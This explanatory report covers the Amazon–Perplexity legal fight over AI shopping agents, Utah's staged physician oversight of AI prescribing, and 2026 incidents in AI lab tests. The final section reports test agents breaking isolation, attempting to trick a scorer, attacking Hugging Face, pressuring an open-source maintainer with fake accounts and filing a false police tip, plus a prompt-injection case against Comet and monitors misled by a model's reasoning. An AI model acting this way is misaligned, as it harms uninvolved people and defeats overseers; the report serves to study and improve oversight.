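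The CFAA doesn't specify whose authorisation matters when the account belongs to one party and the computers to another. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed this question in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked it, but Power carried on.

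The court held that Power could reasonably have relied on its users' consent at first, but not after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. It compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can let that person open the box, but the bank decides who may enter the building. Under this rule:

authorised access = user's permission AND no express refusal by the platform

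Facebook's letter was crucial because breaking a website's terms of use was not enough by itself to make Power liable. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Amazon's federal claims fail because they rest on contractual rules, which the CFAA was not designed to enforce. But Amazon, like Facebook, had also refused access directly and put up a block.

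### The rulings

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had indicated at a hearing that the decision was close. Her order cited strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the order required Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

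At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, Stockopedia reported.

On 4 August the three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and Smith reasoned that the agent is only a tool. On the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon's computers with the tool's help, while Perplexity only receives screenshots and sends instructions. The panel did not treat the 2016 case as settling who accesses the computers, because that court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could make customers accomplices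 to a crime.

The ruling therefore did not change the 2016 rule about permission. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel considered who accesses Amazon's computers, not whether Perplexity had authorisation. If only the customer accesses them, there is no separate access by Perplexity for Amazon to refuse under the CFAA.

This distinction depends on how Comet is built. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if Comet lost its connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, counters that Perplexity could run a less powerful model on the user's computer, and Amazon would probably object just as much. But the post also notes that requests from a user's computer don't prove that the user is directing them. A company could send commands through the browser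 that the user never asked for. The panel left open whether Perplexity might have that kind of control on different facts. An agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers would contact Amazon directly, so the developer's case would look more like Power's.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The new complaint relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Under the August ruling, Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That ruling decided only the injunction, so the lawsuit went back to the district court with no final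 judgment on whether Perplexity broke the law.

### Perplexity's argument

Perplexity compares Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at Amazon's checkout. It argues that nobody would say Apple had entered Amazon's computers, and that its agent, like Safari, has no intent apart from the user's instructions. In its view, a customer may ignore advertisements, compare products and place an order, and may use software to do the same things faster.

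Educated Guesswork adds that if a website can choose its visitors' software through its terms of use, it could also forbid ad blockers and sue any browser maker that includes one. The post also defends Comet's disguise on the grounds that browsers have long imitated each other, because websites often give unfamiliar browsers a worse version of a page. Chrome's user-agent string mentions Mozilla and Safari, and a smaller browser, Vivaldi, mostly sends Chrome's string. That explains why a new browser might imitate Chrome by default, but it is a weaker defence once a website has directly asked the company to identify its agent.

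### Amazon's argument

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. It also says Comet endangers customers' data. The browser maker Brave demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing planted instructions. Those instructions let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and steal email from Gmail. On Amazon, a dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product photo. If Amazon knows an agent is using its site, it can watch for such attacks or ask the customer to confirm an order.

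Amazon's other concern is the quality of the shopping. Kaba warns in the letter that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Early reviews of the agent gave this concern some support, since customers didn't always get what they wanted, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The appeals panel found the evidence for both harms weak. Only one of the security risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. The panel called the harm to the shopping experience abstract, and thought it unclear how far customers would blame the agent for it, since they had chosen to use the agent. The weakness of the evidence matters less outside court, because an injunction requires proof that serious harm is likely, while a retailer can reasonably take precautions before any customer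 has been harmed.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its claim that it may refuse them all. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a site can block any agent that identifies itself. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, so Comet probably could not have kept shopping there if it had identified itself. Amazon's security argument would be more convincing if the company allowed identified agents that met a published standard.

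### What each company stands to gain

Sellers pay Amazon to show their products high on the page, and an agent can skip those listings. FindLaw reports that Perplexity says this is Amazon's real concern, which Amazon disputes. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and has tested Buy For Me, which purchases goods from other companies' websites. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners that make agents. A right to refuse agents would give Amazon more bargaining power in those talks.

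Perplexity, which was valued at $21 billion early in 2026 according to Courthouse News, needs large shops to let its agent in. Perplexity may also gain data, because its terms, according to Kaba, give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon and Perplexity both say they are protecting the customer, but each would profit from controlling what the customer sees.

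### Limits a website can enforce

Websites have several ways to restrict agents, and some of them work only if the agent cooperates.

| Method | How it works | Can an agent ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The site's contract with its customers forbids or restricts agents | Yes, but the site may close the account or sue |
| robots.txt | A public file asks named automated visitors to stay away | Yes |
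| User-agent string | The visitor's software names itself | Yes, by sending another browser's name |
| Signed identification | The agent's developer signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature | It can leave the signature off, but it can't forge another developer's |
| Rate cap | The server rejects requests above a set number per account or internet address | No, but it can stay below the cap or spread requests over several addresses |
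| Blocking | The server rejects requests that it recognises as an agent's | No, unless the agent changes whatever gave it away |

In August 2025 Amazon used robots.txt to tell automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away. Compliance with the file is voluntary, and Perplexity had not always complied. *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent* cites an earlier finding by Robb Knight that the company ignored robots.txt and loaded pages for its users without sending its advertised user-agent string.

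A rate cap is more useful against software that copies thousands of pages than against an agent that buys one shirt. Signed identification is reliable when an agent wants to be recognised, but ordinary browsers send no signature, so an agent that omits one can still pass for a person. To prevent this, a site would have to make every visitor prove what software they are running. Educated Guesswork objects to such checks because they would let sites stop people from using the browser of their choice.

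Blocking can work even when an agent doesn't identify itself. In September 2026 Meta declined to remove Amazon from the sites its new assistant, Muse, could shop on. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon still detected and blocked it. Users saw a pop-up saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. They could not override the block, though Perplexity had removed a similar one for its users with a single software update.

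### What a final ruling would change

If Amazon won under the CFAA, a website's express refusal would override a customer's consent to let an agent use their account. A developer whose agent continued to access the site after receiving a letter refusing access would risk criminal liability as well as a lawsuit. Amazon would have to show only that it had refused access and that the law's other conditions were met, not that it had good reasons for refusing.

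If the August reasoning stands, an agent that runs on a customer's computer has the customer's permissions under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider this question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), and courts in other circuits don't have to follow it. Amazon could still block agents and enforce its terms, perhaps by closing the accounts of customers who use agents. The shopper would then bear the loss instead of Perplexity.

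If Amazon won on contract law alone, its own Conditions of Use would still set the limit on agents, but the ruling would not make breaching them a crime. Congress could take the decision about which agents to allow away from platforms by passing Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would let users authorise agents on large platforms on the same terms as themselves. A site like Amazon could then no longer refuse an agent just because it was an agent.

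## Utah's staged limits on AI prescribing

Utah sets limits on individual AI products in a contract with each company. Several contracts allow an AI system to prescribe medicine, with physicians checking every decision at first and only a sample later. The company and the state agree on these stages before the first patient enrols, whereas Claude Code's users loosened their limits one prompt at a time.

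### How a company gets an exemption

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company and study what happens. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign the exemption. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An exemption lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

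The company writes a proposal that includes a safety plan. Outside clinicians review it, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision. The company also gives the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy a demonstration version that the office can try to break, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The company can propose its own safety benchmarks, but the office and the licensing division must approve them. The final proposal becomes part of a published contract.

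### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The first medical exemption went to Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. State officials and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the drug is working. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

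Doctronic's proposal set out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The proposal lists what Doctronic would measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum score for moving to the next phase. The state has to approve the move to Phase 2, so its officials must judge whether the results are good enough. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions under a later contract, does have minimum scores. Physicians must agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

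Utah has since tightened Doctronic's first phase by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. The pilot covered 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, so 250 prescriptions in total would have averaged 1.3 per drug. The list includes both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban, and a good record with vitamins is little evidence about blood thinners. The state also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

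### Nolla's acne treatments

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and goes further, because its AI diagnoses a condition and starts treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, subscribers answer health questions and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos and recommends a treatment. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to a clinician.

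The AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected. The state calls these exclusions hard stops.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the AI makes them for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's FAQ and Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, describe the stages somewhat differently.

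| Stage | As announced | Fadul, to KSL | State's FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 100 patients | First 100 patients | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Review after issue | Up to the 500th patient | About the next 500 patients | Weekly |
| Later checks | Weekly sample | Less rigorous | Monthly audit of at least 10%, plus every reported injury or disagreement |

The FAQ also sets a condition for leaving the first stage: physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". If that condition applies in full, 100 patients may not be enough to advance. If the program does advance after 100 patients, no physician will see the 150th patient's prescription until after the pharmacy does.

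### What 100 clean cases can prove

Suppose the first 100 patients produce no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

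p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the thresholds in the two pilots.

| Cases without an error | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% |

These numbers are enough to find common mistakes, such as regularly choosing too strong a cream, but not rare serious harm. Suppose one prescription in 2,000 seriously injures someone. The pilot would have a 95% chance of seeing no such injury in its first 100 patients, and a 78% chance of seeing none in 500. If it then grew to 20,000 patients, about 10 would be seriously injured. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 6,000 cases without a serious injury.

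Nolla's list of permitted drugs therefore does more than the schedule to prevent serious harm. The wrong acne cream usually causes irritation, and the AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects. Doctronic's list includes drugs for which a mistake can be fatal, so preventing serious harm in its pilot depends more on how many cases are reviewed.

The hard-stop condition is also weaker than it looks, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have been turned away and the AI caught all 10, its true miss rate could still be about 26%. The 95% agreement rule permits five disagreements in 100 cases, and the true disagreement rate could then be about 10%. Many disagreements would be harmless, since two physicians often choose different creams for the same patient.

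In the last stage, the audit covers 10% of prescriptions, so it has only a 10% chance of including any particular mistake. It works better for common mistakes. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong prescription.

All these calculations assume that later patients resemble the early ones, which may not be true. The first people to sign up for an AI prescriber may be younger and more careful with the photos than those who arrive after an advertising campaign. Some later patients may have learned which answers get a prescription and may leave out a pregnancy. Nolla could also update its model, in which case the first 100 cases would be evidence about an older version. Some side effects take weeks to appear, and by then a fast-growing pilot could be in its next stage.

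Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none had errors and they resembled real patients, the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.03%. But he gave no error count, and test cases can't show how paying customers will answer the questions.

### Early results

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed cases where physicians had disagreed with the AI and rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The pilot was still in Phase 1, and the office had no robust evidence of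 benefits.

According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI was generally too cautious. The agreement rate is encouraging, since the rate between physicians is about the highest an AI could reach. But approval fatigue among the reviewing physicians could also raise the AI's rate.

Doctronic's original evidence was less relevant. In its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

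### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment. Without that decision, patients could stay on unsuitable medicine for years.

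The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. They described the board's role as advisory and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

The state's reply addresses the demand for an immediate halt better than it addresses the underlying objection. Physician approval made the pilot reasonably safe in April, but the later phases are meant to remove that approval. The state's stronger argument is that the AI has to ask about the same things the board wants a physician to reassess. Doctronic adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI may be more thorough than current practice, though less thorough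 than the review the board wants.

A physician may also know things the patient doesn't mention. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records. The slides for the board list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the programme "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice" (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The Utah Academy of Family Physicians also had "significant concerns", and *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". But Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he didn't see the pilot as a major concern.

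The board gained some influence from the dispute, though it still can't stop a pilot itself. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members had been involved in developing the Nolla pilot.

### Stopping a pilot and paying for harm

The state can end any of these agreements at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic can also end its own. After a severe injury, data breach or critical failure in a pilot like Nolla's, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians automatically go back to reviewing every prescription. In the case of an injury, this depends on the company finding out, which it may not if the patient simply goes to a hospital.

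For a single prescription, a patient can ask for a physician at any point. In the renewal pilots, a pharmacist with doubts can also refer the case to a physician.

Changing the limits takes more agreement than ending the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Nolla contract, requires every party to sign an amendment. Neither Nolla nor the state can therefore change the limits alone, although the state can threaten to cancel if Nolla won't accept tighter ones. Fadul already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control, but the trial of acne creams would be poor evidence for either change.

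Patients keep their right to sue. Nolla's contract bars it from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, though self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay claims. Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes, according to a source quoted by Drug Topics (2026).

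A physician's name appears on every prescription, even when the AI made the decision. Under Doctronic's contract, the state agrees not to discipline a physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient, although the FAQ describes physicians' licensing standards as "untouched". An injured patient could still sue the physician. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the two state agencies, so the officials who approved the limits bear little of the financial loss when a limit is wrong.

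### Rules that leave the numbers to firms

The European Union's AI Act requires limits and human oversight for high-risk systems but doesn't set a schedule like Utah's. Under Article 14, the company that develops a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limitations, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

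Neither article gives a maximum error rate or a number of cases that a person must review first. The American safety rule for refineries likewise leaves such figures to the operator. The one number in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI prescriber would probably fall into the second group.

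Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary framework for AI agents in 2026. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access before deployment, require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and introduce agents gradually. Each organisation decides which actions count as high-stakes and how gradually to introduce agents.

Leaving the numbers open makes sense, since no single figure would suit both hiring software and an insulin pump. But a hospital that followed the European or Singaporean rules could decide that 20 supervised cases were enough, and patients might never learn the figure. Utah makes the company commit to a number in a public contract, so the medical board, or anyone who knows the rule of three, can challenge it. This approach takes months of negotiation and review for each product. Utah's FAQ covers five clinical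 pilots, while the EU's rules have to work for thousands of systems.

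## The limits AI labs put on their own agents during tests

An AI lab that tests its own agents normally sets the limits without outside agreement, unlike companies in Utah's programme, which agree on limits with the state before an AI system treats anyone. The lab is both developer and deployer: it trains the model, writes the task, chooses which computers the agents can reach and decides how closely to watch them. Many of these tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems, which helps the lab decide whether to release it. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, because those safeguards would hide what the model can do. The remaining limits are the sandbox that isolates the agent, the written instructions and any monitoring.

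In July 2026, agents in three tests acted on real people and organisations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each ran one of the tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later investigated what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that the agents could attack their own targets and install software from an internal store, but OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and off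 the internet.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them exercises with no solution, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. They believed the scorer checked how they had obtained the flag, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

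KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the FBI also knew before OpenAI did. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring.

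On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If the allegation is true, outsiders could not have judged OpenAI's limits from what it had published, although the count doesn't measure how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

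California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. California also wants court orders to stop the alleged practices. These could matter more than the money because they would give a court some say over how OpenAI runs its tests.

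### The UK institute's open internet connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. In its July test, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents needed to download tools and that a capable human attacker would also have internet access. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. AISI therefore chose the limits, but it needed the developers' cooperation to remove some of them.

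AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

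The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, because AISI was not sure that models trained to behave well needed one. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed, but the misconduct also occurred in runs without this mistake.

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. As a result, the limit stayed in place after the evidence for it had stopped applying.

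An explicit instruction not to attack would probably have helped, but might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulated internet to re-create the moment before the attack on the maintainer, and added information to the summary of earlier work from which Mythos 5 continued. After 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

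That is a large improvement, but with so few runs the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. A tester would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might work better. Even so, the result supports AISI's decision to rely more on network controls. The institute now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also checks that each task can be solved by permitted means.

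### Anthropic's false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less severe behaviour on a wider range of websites. Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or payment, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It described the real-world impact as minimal.

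Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions. Claude was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". In a Philadelphia police form on a page about an unsolved homicide, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

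Anthropic's list had the same weakness as the gate in Dhuri's experiment, since it covered only the dangers someone had thought of. It also left the model to decide whether a false tip was "destructive". Banning all web forms would have ruled out many ordinary tasks, but Anthropic could have used saved copies of pages or excluded sites where a false entry might hurt somebody. Because it chose pages at random, the organisations its model would contact were also random.

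Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police said the tip had been flagged as spam and never reached investigators, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their complaint is still reasonable, because a false witness can mislead detectives within days. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

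### How late the testers found out

Anthropic had already found more serious incidents in hacking tests built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in September.

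| Test | When the agents acted | Who discovered it | When the tester knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | From 11 July | Hugging Face | Days after Hugging Face had stopped it |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 25–28 July | AISI's security team | 28 July |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, in its logs | 28 September |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | August |

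AISI was the quickest to respond, stopping every run within an hour of the first alert. But that alert came from general network security, because nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs:

141,000 ÷ 6 = 23,500

Misconduct in one run in 23,500 is rare, but labs repeat these exercises many thousands of times, so it will eventually affect somebody. The rate depends heavily on the set-up. In AISI's test, where every agent had a connection and the task was hard, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five.

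In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Its new rules, published on 31 August, require hacking tests to run without internet access by default, and testers must verify the isolation each time. The instructions must state which targets and actions are allowed. A live monitor must end any run that leaves this scope and alert a person. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same rules, so the company now also influences the limits that outside testers set.

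Monitors also differ in what they catch. Anthropic tested several on the records of its three main incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk. Anthropic had withheld Claude's explanations from auto mode's classifier to avoid this problem, and that classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour in the company's tests.

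### Realistic tests and the people outside them

A good argument for wide limits is that if a model never gets the tools a real attacker would have, its developer or a government may underestimate it, and the public could face greater danger later. Sealed simulations are also becoming harder to interpret because models notice them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis for this reason. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in that part, perhaps partly because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic faced the opposite problem when it re-created the Mythos 5 package incident. Its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do in a real one.

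Realism doesn't justify all three events. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents and failed, so it can't defend the outcome as necessary for a realistic test. Anthropic's exercise with random web pages wasn't measuring how dangerous a hacker Claude could be. The realism argument fits AISI's test best, but the agents needed the internet partly to download tools, and AISI could have limited them to approved sources. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

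AISI later reproduced the attack in a simulation, without exposing anyone. Six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The simulation shows that testers can study a known danger without using strangers as targets. It doesn't prove that a simulation would have revealed the behaviour initially, because the researchers already knew what to look for. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

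The outsiders had no chance to refuse. Hugging Face and the maintainer didn't know that a test was taking place, whereas Amazon knew that Perplexity's agent was in its store and could send a letter. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, so people who had only stored data with the company were exposed too. Outsiders also provided much of the protection. Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion, the maintainer rejected the code, and the tip went to spam. AISI acknowledges that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

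Giving an agent wide limits inside a sealed network is much easier to justify than giving it wide access to other people's systems. Security firms hired to attack a company's defences normally get written consent first, along with a list of what they may touch. When a test needs a real target, a lab could recruit organisations on similar terms, although an agent that ignored those terms could still reach someone who hadn't agreed.

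### Outside observers

Labs have since let more outsiders see how they test. The Decoder reported that METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. METR's investigation at OpenAI was planned as one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total. Anthropic made a longer arrangement with METR in October and announced it in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

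| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | OpenAI's four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days on site and more than 1,000 transcripts | Six METR staff with access like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR wrote its own report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| The company's powers | Redact any non-public information | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

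The terms at Anthropic apply only to METR. The company's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

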